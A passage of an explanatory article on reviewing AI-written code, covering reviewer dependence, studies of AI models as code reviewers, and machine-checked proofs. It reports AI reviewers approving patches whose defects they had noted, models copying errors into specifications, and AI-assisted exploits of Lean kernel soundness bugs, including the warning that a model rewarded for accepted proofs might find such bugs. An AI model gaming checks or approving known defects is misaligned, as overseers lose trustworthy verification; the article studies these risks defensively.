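| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

At low dependence, the second checker repeats the first one's miss one time in 20 and otherwise checks independently. The fraction rises to one in seven at moderate dependence and one half at high dependence. Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions by judgement, with control rooms in mind, so the results are rough guides for code review.

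The formulas do show when a better reviewer stops helping. If the company replaces the second reviewer with one who misses only 1% of defects when working alone, the new reviewer still misses 15.1% of the defects the first reviewer missed, assuming moderate dependence. Keeping the original second reviewer and reducing dependence from moderate to low brings this down to 14.5%, and probably costs less.

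Even reviewers who never speak to each other can be more than moderately dependent. In the earlier example of easy and hard defects, the second reviewer missed 36% of the defects the first had missed, while the formula for moderate dependence gives 31%.

The engineer who submits the agent's code may skim it because a colleague will review it. The colleague may skim it because she assumes the engineer has read it and because the tests pass. People do this with human-written code too, but the author has at least thought about each line while writing it, whereas possibly no person has done that for the agent's forty lines.

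The pump company can reduce this dependence by changing what each person sees and does. Before opening the code or the agent's summary, the reviewer could read the requirement and write down what should happen when a nurse swaps the battery. If there are two reviewers, neither should see the other's verdict until both have finished. One can also trace each alarm time to its requirement while the other works through swaps, pauses and shutdowns.

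### Signs that review has become nominal

Reading speed is the easiest sign to measure. A reviewer who approves 600 lines four minutes after opening them has read at 9,000 lines an hour, 45 times the rate at which Kemerer and Paulk's engineers still missed nearly half of their defects. Review software usually records when a reviewer opens and approves a change, but it can't show whether she was reading in between.

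Approvals without comments are weaker evidence of poor review, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing may write nothing. They are stronger evidence if their share rises with the workload, as He and colleagues found at the company they studied. It is also a bad sign if reviewers comment no more on 400 lines than on 40, or almost never send anything back.

The most direct test is to plant defects in the reviewers' everyday work, as long as someone makes sure the planted defects never reach a real pump. A company can also trace each fault that a hospital reports back to the review that missed it. Few companies could do such tracing now, since only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no review measures.

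### Smaller changes, checklists and sign-off

Splitting a large change into small ones lets the reviewer finish each one in a single sitting and keep all of it in mind, though it doesn't reduce the total number of lines to read. Splitting takes an agent very little effort, so the company can reject any change over, say, 200 lines. Two changes that each look fine alone may still work together incorrectly, so someone should also review the finished feature as a whole.

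A clear description of each change also helps the reviewer. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description. An agent can write one every time, but if it has misunderstood the task, a fluent description may pass the misunderstanding on to the reviewer. The engineer who requested the change should therefore write down, in her own words, what she asked for.

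The evidence on checklists is mixed. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone checking another person's routine work misses 20% of errors without written materials, 10% with them, and 1% when the checker has to do something active, such as take a measurement. In *Less Is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review code that contained a vulnerability. Telling them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it, but also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve the results further.

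Knowing what kind of defect to look for seems to help reviewers most. A checklist should help more with omissions than with other defects, because omissions are hard to notice when there is no faulty line to see. For the pump, "Show where the code handles a battery swap" would work better than "Is the error handling adequate?", because the reviewer has to find the lines to answer it.

Required sign-off means nobody can merge a change until a named expert approves it. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, authorization rules, database structures and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. One engineer told Chen and Stratton about a stricter rule. The engineer's company traced outages to AI-written code and then began requiring a senior engineer to approve all such code.

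The second rule is simpler but uses expert time on trivial changes, and the experts may soon start approving them without reading them. To avoid this, Meta lets some changes skip human review. Its system, RADAR, excludes certain code from this exemption, such as code subject to financial reporting law, and uses a statistical model to score the risk of the rest. An AI reviewer must also find no sign of risk before the system accepts a change.

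Risk scores can miss many of the changes that cause incidents. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so if people read only the flagged changes, the other 40% would be merged unread. Changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but Meta had selected them for low risk, so they would probably have caused few incidents under any kind of review. The pump company would do better to sort changes by the harm they could do and have an expert read every change that affects an alarm.

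CodeRabbit also uses its engineers' track records to decide whose work needs human review. Most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, but the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review has to send their work to a human reviewer until their record improves. A company could apply the same rule to an AI agent, as long as it starts a new record whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

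A sign-off also makes clear who answers for the code. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. About 48% of respondents chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. At the pump company, the expert should state what she checked when she signs, for example that she traced all four alarm times to the requirement and followed the code through a battery swap. She also needs time set aside for the checks and the authority to refuse to sign.

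## Review by a second AI model

A company whose engineers can't read every change may have an AI model review the changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, more changes received an AI review than a human one by April 2026. The model reads each change and a description of the task, then returns a verdict and a list of findings, usually within about a minute and for a few cents.

How much such a review finds depends partly on four choices:

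- The reviewer can be the model that wrote the code or a different one.
- It can continue the conversation in which the agent wrote the code, or start a new one.
- It can only read the code, or it can also run the code and write its own tests.
- It can work at low or high effort. Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason and how many commands they run before they answer.

### How many wrong patches three AI reviewers accepted

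In November 2026, Shen and colleagues compared three Anthropic models as reviewers: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, in descending order of price. Each model reviewed the same 90 Django patches at low, medium and high effort. AI agents had written the patches, and all 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stronger SWE-ABS tests and a later check of each label.

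The conditions favoured the reviewers in most respects. Each one started afresh, without seeing the messages of the agent that wrote the patch. It had the problem description and the whole project, and could run the code and write its own tests. It had no internet access, so it could not look up the human fix. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

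| Reviewer | Miss rate at low, medium and high effort | False alarm rate at low, medium and high effort | Average cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% | 5 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% | 0.8 cents |

In every setting, the reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. These patches had already passed a set of tests, so the same reviewers would probably miss a smaller share of the defects in untested code.

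The models reviewed patches better at higher effort. At high effort, Opus rejected 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and did the reverse for one. Nearly all of Opus's gain came between low and medium effort, while Sonnet and Haiku kept improving up to high effort. Only the Opus comparison followed a plan published beforehand, so the results for the two smaller models are more tentative.

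At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any reasoning, and six of them were wrong. It also ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews. Across all three models, no review that skipped reasoning ended in a rejection. A company that buys AI reviews should therefore find out which effort setting they use.

Reviewers also sometimes noticed a defect and still approved the patch. Across all settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described its defect in their comments. For Opus at high effort, this happened in 14 of 25 cases. An engineer who acted on those comments might have reduced the misses from 25 to 11. But the researchers did not count how many correct patches drew similar comments, so we can't tell how many false alarms the engineer would have had to investigate.

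### Which of the misses were real

Two of the three authors work on Trust My Bot, software that has an AI model review code before it is merged into a shared codebase. Developers of a review product would presumably prefer low miss rates, so their interest does not explain the high ones. An AI agent running on Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper.

The study covers one public project, and Opus had probably seen much of it in training. When the researchers gave Opus only the problem descriptions and asked it to write the official fixes, for 38 of 67 problems it reproduced every line that it could not have copied from the description. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it fully remembered, and 31% for the others. It may have compared those patches with the fix it remembered instead of with the problem, or those problems may have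 been harder. Its miss rate on a company's private code could be higher or lower.

The labels are the main source of doubt, since 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong may have failed only because the tests were too strict. If all 32 were correct, Opus at high effort would have missed 8 of the remaining 23 (35%), Sonnet 9 and Haiku 11. Twenty-three patches are too few to confirm that more effort helps. Only six patches clearly lacked something the description required, and Opus missed one of those at medium and high effort. Opus itself made these judgements, and no person has checked them.

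### What an AI review leaves behind

A company can put these figures into the formula for the residual defect rate to estimate what share of the patches it accepts would be wrong. Shen and colleagues report that SWE-ABS rejects 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. Suppose 1,000 such patches, 167 of them wrong, go to Opus at high effort. Opus accepts 45% of the wrong patches, or about 76. It also rejects about 48 of the 833 correct patches and accepts the other 785. About 8.8% of the accepted patches (76 out of 861) are then wrong.

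Review at high effort roughly halved the share of wrong patches, while review at low effort would have reduced it only to 12.5%. If all 32 disputed patches were correct, about 7% of the incoming patches would have been wrong, and review at high effort would have reduced that to about 3%. Either way, the rate after review is far above one defective change in 1,000.

Adding a second reviewer from the same model family would have changed little. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 13 of the same patches, but they both missed 21. Haiku therefore missed 81% of the wrong patches Opus missed, more than the 75% that Swain and Guttmann's formula gives for high dependence between two people. Accepting only patches that both models approved would have lowered the residual defect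 rate from 9.1% to about 8%, compared with a little over 5% if their misses had been independent.

As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the reason is that some defects are hard for every reviewer. The patch under review explained 56% of the variation in what these reviewers caught, and the choice of model and effort explained 5%.

### Reviewers from another developer

A model from a different developer might miss different defects than the model that produced the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. The reviewers were the same Claude model in a new session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

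Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the errors (42.7%). A mixed pair of one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%). But on the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer regardless of the work's author.

The mixed pair's misses were also correlated. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the planted errors, but 69% of those that Claude missed. The correlation was weaker than between Opus and Haiku on the Django patches, though the tasks are too different to compare closely.

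Using a different model did not help if that model was weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, scored no higher than Claude did in a new session. Claude also scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the programs, counting both errors found and false findings, though every outside model scored higher than Claude on the tutorials. A pump company mostly cares about the programs. Outside reviewers also introduced a new kind of false finding, objecting in 136 of their 1,995 false findings that a feature or tool did not exist, possibly because it was missing from their training data.

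Song's results are suggestive at best. A program matched the reviews' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The material was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, and the program may have missed some correct findings in those. This could explain some of the mixed pair's 14-point advantage.

Broader evidence suggests that models from different developers make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

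Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and differed in design. If this trend has continued since 2025, a company now gains less independence by buying its reviewer elsewhere than it would have with older models. The study does not measure code review, and it doesn't show how often two models both get the same question wrong.

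Shared errors distort a reviewing model's verdicts. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The effect was largest for models from the grader's own developer.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 37 openly available models solve puzzles, answer questions, and judge their own and each other's solutions. It measured how much the share of correct answers rises when only the solutions the reviewer accepts are kept. (On the Django patches, this gain would be 7.9 percentage points for Opus at high effort.) The gain was largest when the two models came from different families and smallest when a model judged its own work. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more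 often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

Stronger models gained almost nothing from reviewing themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from one recent model family, Qwen3, and in 1–2% of answers from two older families. A second check by the same model may therefore mostly repeat the first.

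Reviewers also helped more with sudoku and mathematics than with factual questions. A proposed solution to a sudoku or mathematics problem is easier to check than to find, whereas checking a factual answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

### How models treat their own mistakes

A model that accepts its own wrong answers may favour its own work, or it may be lenient towards every model's answers. To separate these explanations, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in new conversations where nothing indicated which model had given an answer.

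All six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the other models' wrong answers, after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A judge that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

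The models did not know whose answers they were judging, so the most likely explanation is that they made the same mistake twice. When they answered the questions again without seeing the wrong answers, they made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. Larger models reviewing code may behave differently, but a company shouldn't assume that hiding the author's name makes a review independent.

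Reviewing work in the same conversation that produced it can add a separate bias. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for SWE-bench problems and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. When a model rated its own patches in a new conversation, it ranked a patch that passed the tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in a later message of the same conversation, and to 89% when it included the rating in the same reply as the patch. The shared conversation mostly raised the ratings of the failing patches.

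Merely telling a model that it had written the patch did not have this effect, and allowing more reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small, as it may be. In Song's experiment, Claude scored 1.5 points higher in a new session than in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 99% figure is compatible with the high miss rates on the Django patches because the two results concern different kinds of defect. Khullar and colleagues counted a patch as wrong if it failed the ordinary tests, whereas all the Django patches had passed such tests. An AI reviewer that is good at spotting defects the ordinary tests catch mostly duplicates tests the company already runs.

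### Rules that the code does not reveal

Some defects cannot be detected from the code alone. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions and asked AI tools to review them without a specification. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a loop that ends at the wrong point, Claude found all five in every run.

The results were very different when the code broke a rule of a particular industry. Four tools reviewed five such functions, five times each:

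| What the function got wrong | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical code may be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| How to check a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
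| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The required fuel reserve is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, but the fuel function swapped them. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and declared the code correct. Using a different model helped here because Gemini had the rule right. But none of the 20 reviews of the diagnosis function reported that it allowed a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, as a patient's main diagnosis. More votes from the same four tools would not have found this error.

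A review with a miss of this kind can still look careful. In an earlier round, a function that estimates interest rates used the wrong method. Claude reviewed it five times, and each time it raised a plausible worry about whether the data was in order, then approved the calculation.

These are published rules that a model could have learned in training. A pump company will also have rules that appear only in its own documents, such as a requirement that the battery warning assume the highest drug rate the nurse has programmed. An outside model has no access to these rules unless someone supplies them.

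Zietsman discovered by accident how much a written rule matters. In the first version of the interest rate round, a comment at the top of each function stated the industry's rule, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comment. Zietsman removed the comments to test what Claude knew. In another run, Gemini found the specification files on the computer and read them before answering, so Zietsman repeated the run without access to those files.

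Tests written from the specifications caught every planted bug, but this was almost guaranteed because the author of the tests knew where the bugs were. The experiments are also tiny. Claude reviewed the same functions with and without the written rules, but Zietsman gives detection rates only for the reviews without them. The experiments suggest that a written rule helps, but they don't show how much.

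Written requirements can also increase false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models given requirements in prose often judged that correct code failed to meet them, and that asking for explanations and proposed fixes could make this worse. False alarm rates on the Django patches were mostly low, perhaps because those reviewers could run the code and had instructions to ignore minor complaints. Of the 27 false alarms on those patches, 18 described a real defect that the official fix shares.

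### When a second model adds evidence

Suppose the pump agent misreads the requirement and writes code that gives its last warning at two minutes instead of one. If the company asks for a review in the same conversation, the reviewer also reads the agent's misreading. A model from another developer that sees only the code will find a consistent countdown to two minutes and have no reason to object. A reviewer that reads the requirement itself can notice that the one-minute warning is missing, even if it is the same model as the agent, though it may make the same mistake. The company should therefore first give the reviewer the requirement, and then choose a different model if it can find one that reviews at least as well.

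The question put to the reviewer also matters. Jin and colleagues' method identifies one visible detail that would separate the proposed answer from a rival answer. A fresh copy of the model then reports that detail without seeing either answer, and the proposed answer is accepted only if the report supports it. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative they tried. For the pump, the engineer could ask a new reviewer which battery's charge the countdown uses after a swap, without showing it the agent's summary, and compare the reply with the requirement herself.

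A reviewer that can run the code can support its objections with evidence. Of the 232 reviews that rejected one of the Django patches, 216 included a specific input and its result, or a command and its output. An engineer can rerun such an example in a minute, and if the problem recurs, it doesn't matter which model found it or how often that model is wrong.

An approval from the AI reviewer gives her nothing to rerun, so its value depends entirely on how often the reviewer misses defects that the other checks let through. Suppose the tests miss 50 of the agent's past defective changes and the AI reviewer accepts 40 of them. The review catches the other ten, which would otherwise have reached a human reviewer or a pump. The company can decide whether catching those ten justifies the sound changes the reviewer rejects, but it can't yet drop the human review of alarm code.

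## Machine-checked proofs and other results that carry their own evidence

A machine-checked proof lets an engineer confirm an approval herself, just as she can rerun a reviewer's failing example. The producer delivers a program with a proof that it meets the specification, and a separate program, the *proof checker*, accepts or rejects the proof. The checker applies the same test whether the proof came from an expert, a language model or a random text generator, so machine-checked proofs are the strongest case for ignoring who did the work.

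### How a proof checker decides

People write these proofs with a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). They first have to express the claim in a formal language. For the pump, it might be that for every possible sequence of charge levels, button presses and battery swaps, the pump never shuts down on battery unless the one-minute alarm has sounded. In simplified form, the checker then does the following:

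1. It confirms that the claim follows the language's grammar and uses only terms that have definitions.
2. It takes the steps of the proof in order. Each must be an axiom (an assumption built into the system), a theorem it has already accepted, or the result of applying one of a few fixed rules to earlier steps. One rule allows the step "B" after the steps "A" and "if A, then B". The checker only has to compare symbols to confirm that both copies of A match.
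3. If any step fails, it rejects the whole proof.
4. If every step passes and the last one is the claim, it accepts.

In Lean, a core program called the *kernel* checks each proof. It rejects any faulty proof, so the tools that help people write proofs don't need to be small or reliable. A contributor to the Rocq forum makes the same point about Rocq, formerly called Coq, in *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, except for tools that corrupt the computer's memory.

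A correct checker has a miss rate of zero for the claim it checks. The residual defect rate is therefore also zero, no matter how bad the producer is or how many times it retries. The checker can still raise false alarms, because it rejects a true claim if the proof has a gap.

In August 2026, Claude agents took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The proof is about 13 million lines long, and a person reading 200 lines an hour would need more than 30 working years to read it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional comments on priorities. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passed two external checkers. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it published the proof, so anyone can run a checker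 on it.

### Certificates, safe code and checked translations

Some answers are easy to check without a full formal proof. A *certifying algorithm* returns each answer with a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple program confirm the answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) surveys the idea.

Suppose a patient needs several drugs through two infusion lines, and some pairs of drugs must not mix. A program decides whether two lines are enough. If it answers yes, it also lists which drug goes in which line, and a checker confirms that no forbidden pair shares a line. If it answers no, it returns a loop with an odd number of drugs, each of which must not mix with the next, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. The drugs in the loop would have to alternate between the two lines, which is impossible with an odd number. To confirm a no, the checker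 only has to count the drugs and look up each pair. An answer that passes is right even if the program has bugs, provided the list of forbidden pairs is right.

*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula described in a 1997 paper of that name, applies the idea to programs from untrusted sources. The computer's owner sets a safety rule, such as that a program may read only its own memory. The program's author sends a proof along with the code. The owner's computer uses the code to work out what must be true for the program to obey the rule, and accepts the program only if the proof establishes exactly that. If someone alters the code in transit, the original proof will normally fail, and if it still passes, the altered code also obeys the rule.

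*Translation validation* does the same for compilers. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed it in *Translation Validation* (1998) as an alternative to proving that a compiler is always correct. After each compilation, a second program, the validator, tries to prove that the output behaves like the source code. If the proof succeeds, faults elsewhere in the compiler don't matter for this program. If it fails, the compiler may have made a mistake, or the validator may have been unable to handle a complicated optimisation.

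This approach suits a language model, whose output can change from one run to the next. A company could have a model translate old pump code into a newer programming language and check each translation with a validator. Under the aviation rule, the company would probably have to qualify the validator, which is a much smaller program than the model and behaves the same way every time.

### A specification that an empty list satisfies

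A proof covers only what the specification requires. Suppose the engineer asks an agent for a program that sorts numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. The agent could deliver a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification, and the checker correctly accepts the proof.

The engineer can add requirements one at a time. For the input 3, 1, 3, the table shows an output that satisfies each version.

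| Requirements so far | An output that satisfies them |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | (empty list) |
| Also the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also only values that occur in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Also each value as often as in the input | 1, 3, 3 |

Only the last version rules out every wrong answer. Even then, the program might take a year to finish, and if it sorts dose records by time, it could put two records from the same minute in either order.

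A specification can also fail to rule out any program because its conditions never hold. For example, if it requires an alarm when the remaining charge is both below five minutes and above ten, every program meets it.

### Where people found bugs in verified systems

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved in Rocq that its output behaves like the source code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, ran them through several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding the kind of optimisation error they found in every other compiler.

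They did find errors in the parts without a proof, such as the front end, which reads the source code. CompCert's formal description of the processor also omitted a limit on the size of a number within an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that the real processor did not have, even though the proof still held. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the error.

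In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. By reading code and running tests, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in unproved code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the proved code that kept the servers consistent. The researchers then built tests aimed at the boundaries of the verified code, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

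AI-written verified software shows a similar pattern. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the compression library lean-zip was built in about 660 sessions with Claude Code between February and April 2026. One of the library's theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original data. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author removed the proofs and documentation and had a Claude agent attack the remaining code, mostly by fuzzing. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

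The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. A 156-byte file could crash the part that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The same kind of file could cause a memory error in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. This second bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

The theorem by itself also does not prove that the library compresses data, because it would hold for a program that returned the data unchanged.

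### How often AI-written programs come with a meaningful proof

AI models have become much better at writing proofs. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the tool could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person to manage the project. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite an early result in which models produced a complete verified solution to about one of 161 problems in Lean.

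Letting the AI see why a proof failed helps a lot. Wei and colleagues had an AI write Java programs for three robot controllers, extracted formal models from the code, and sent each verification failure back to the AI for correction. All 15 runs ended with every check passing, while none of 30 single attempts did. But the proofs are about the extracted models, so they apply to the Java code only if the models represent it accurately.

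A proof that passes may still establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method, which produced programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no *postcondition*, a statement of what the result must be. For these, the verifier had confirmed, for example, that the program eventually stops, but not that it gives the right answer. A manager who heard only "99.1% verified" would have badly misunderstood the result. The postconditions were missing because of how the original method asked for programs, so the result doesn't show that the model was trying to avoid the hard part.

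Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each proof to refer to a separate specification, which the model also writes. Its programs still sometimes failed hidden tests:

| | Easier exercises | Harder exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

Some failures may have come from the translation into another language or from faulty tests rather than from the specifications. The researchers also checked the specifications of the 1,316 harder programs that were verified and passed the tests. Only 535 of these specifications (40.7%) passed every check, including whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Many programs therefore worked, but their proofs did not establish that they would.

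Models are especially likely to write bad specifications when they are shown incorrect code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models both the written requirements and an incorrect program. When the resulting specification allowed the program to pass, the model had usually copied the program's mistake. Less often, the specification was just too weak. An engineer should therefore have the specification written before showing the model the code, and prevent the model from changing the specification later.

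Comparing an AI-written specification with a trusted one is safer, but the trusted one may be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found faults in 81 of the 161 entries in a benchmark of verified programs. In seven cases, a model had proved its own specification equivalent to a faulty one. Three of the model's specifications contained the same bug as the benchmark's, and two reused a faulty definition from the benchmark. In the other two, no program could satisfy either specification for some inputs, so the equivalence meant nothing.

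### Comparing specifications written in two languages

If there is no trusted specification, a company could have a model write several and keep the most common one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications from one model, eight shared the mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the mistaken version.

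In October 2026, they proposed comparing specifications in two artificial languages instead. The method collects ten ordinary formal specifications from the model, cuts them into fragments, and builds two small languages from the fragments, each able to express all ten. The cuts fall in different places for the two languages, so the model can't reuse the structure of its answer in one when it writes in the other. The model then writes ten specifications in each language, and an automatic solver compares them. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

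Using the two languages made shared mistakes a little less common. The table shows how often two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way.

| Exercises | Both in one standard language | One in each artificial language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder) | 10.1% | 5.7% |

Between 44% and 81% of the accepted specifications were correct, depending on the model, the exercises and how strictly the researchers scored them. With voting, between 26% and 70% were correct. A specification counted as correct if it accepted the reference answers and rejected every wrong program in the test set, so some of the "correct" ones may have errors that the tests missed. The method accepted a specification for only 29.8% of the easier tasks and 8.8% of the harder ones. The models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, were small, and larger models may do better.

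An engineer who accepted these specifications without reading them would often prove the wrong thing. The disagreements between specifications may be more useful to her, because they can show where a task is ambiguous. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another, but its description doesn't cover the case where the word being searched for is empty. For that case, eight of ten specifications in one language required the answer "no", while all ten in the other required "yes". The person who wrote the task can resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence.

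### Bugs in the proof checkers

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. The most serious kind, a *soundness bug*, lets someone prove a contradiction, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that any other statement then follows. Such bugs are rare, but *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) reports four ways to prove a contradiction, found while rewriting the checker of an older proof assistant.

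In 2026, AI models began to find bugs in proof checkers. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reported that the disproof passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda. It exploited a different bug in each, according to excerpts that skybrian posted from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The nanoda bug already had a fix, but Kumar had used a week-old version of the checker.

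In September, Lean's release notes listed three more ways to prove a contradiction, which an OpenAI researcher had found using the company's internal models. Nanoda had also accepted one of the false proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told users to expect more of this because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

A checker with such a bug no longer has a miss rate of zero, and the rate again depends on the producer. The three September bugs all required deliberately constructed input, so someone honestly trying to prove a theorem would be very unlikely to trigger one, but a model that has learned to get proofs accepted by any means might find one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) therefore recommends the strictest available checking whenever accepted proofs determine a model's rewards in training.

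Lean can accept a false proof even without a bug in its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny "proof" that relies on a command for running compiled code. For one operation on text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The proof used this mismatch to derive a contradiction. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms in Lean would have seen an extra one, the assumption that the compiler is right.

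An engineer who receives a proof from an AI agent can protect herself against most of this. She should keep the claim in a file the agent can't edit and use Lean's comparator tool to confirm that the agent proved that exact claim from permitted axioms. This would catch the Trail of Bits trick but not the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", which was exploitable even through comparator, according to Lean's release notes. She should therefore also run an up-to-date independent checker.

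The choice of checker matters. Lean4lean, for example, shared the Collatz bug because its developer had adapted the faulty code from the official kernel. A proof can be rechecked without new work from its producer. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed its checks in August, before the September repairs, and anyone worried about those bugs can run it through the repaired checker.

### What remains for people to judge

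If an agent proves the pump's alarm code correct, the engineer can skip the proof but still has to read the specification and every definition it uses. If the agent defined "the alarm has sounded" as "the program has called the alarm routine", the proof would hold even for a pump with a broken loudspeaker.

This is much less reading than 13 million lines, but it can be harder than it looks. Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries, and Anthropic could compare its version with one in Lean's main mathematical library. But there is no agreed formal statement of what an infusion pump should do. The engineer can test her specification by writing down some dangerous behaviours, such as sounding every alarm at once and then shutting down, and checking that the specification rejects them. She should also confirm that at least one acceptable pump could satisfy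 it.

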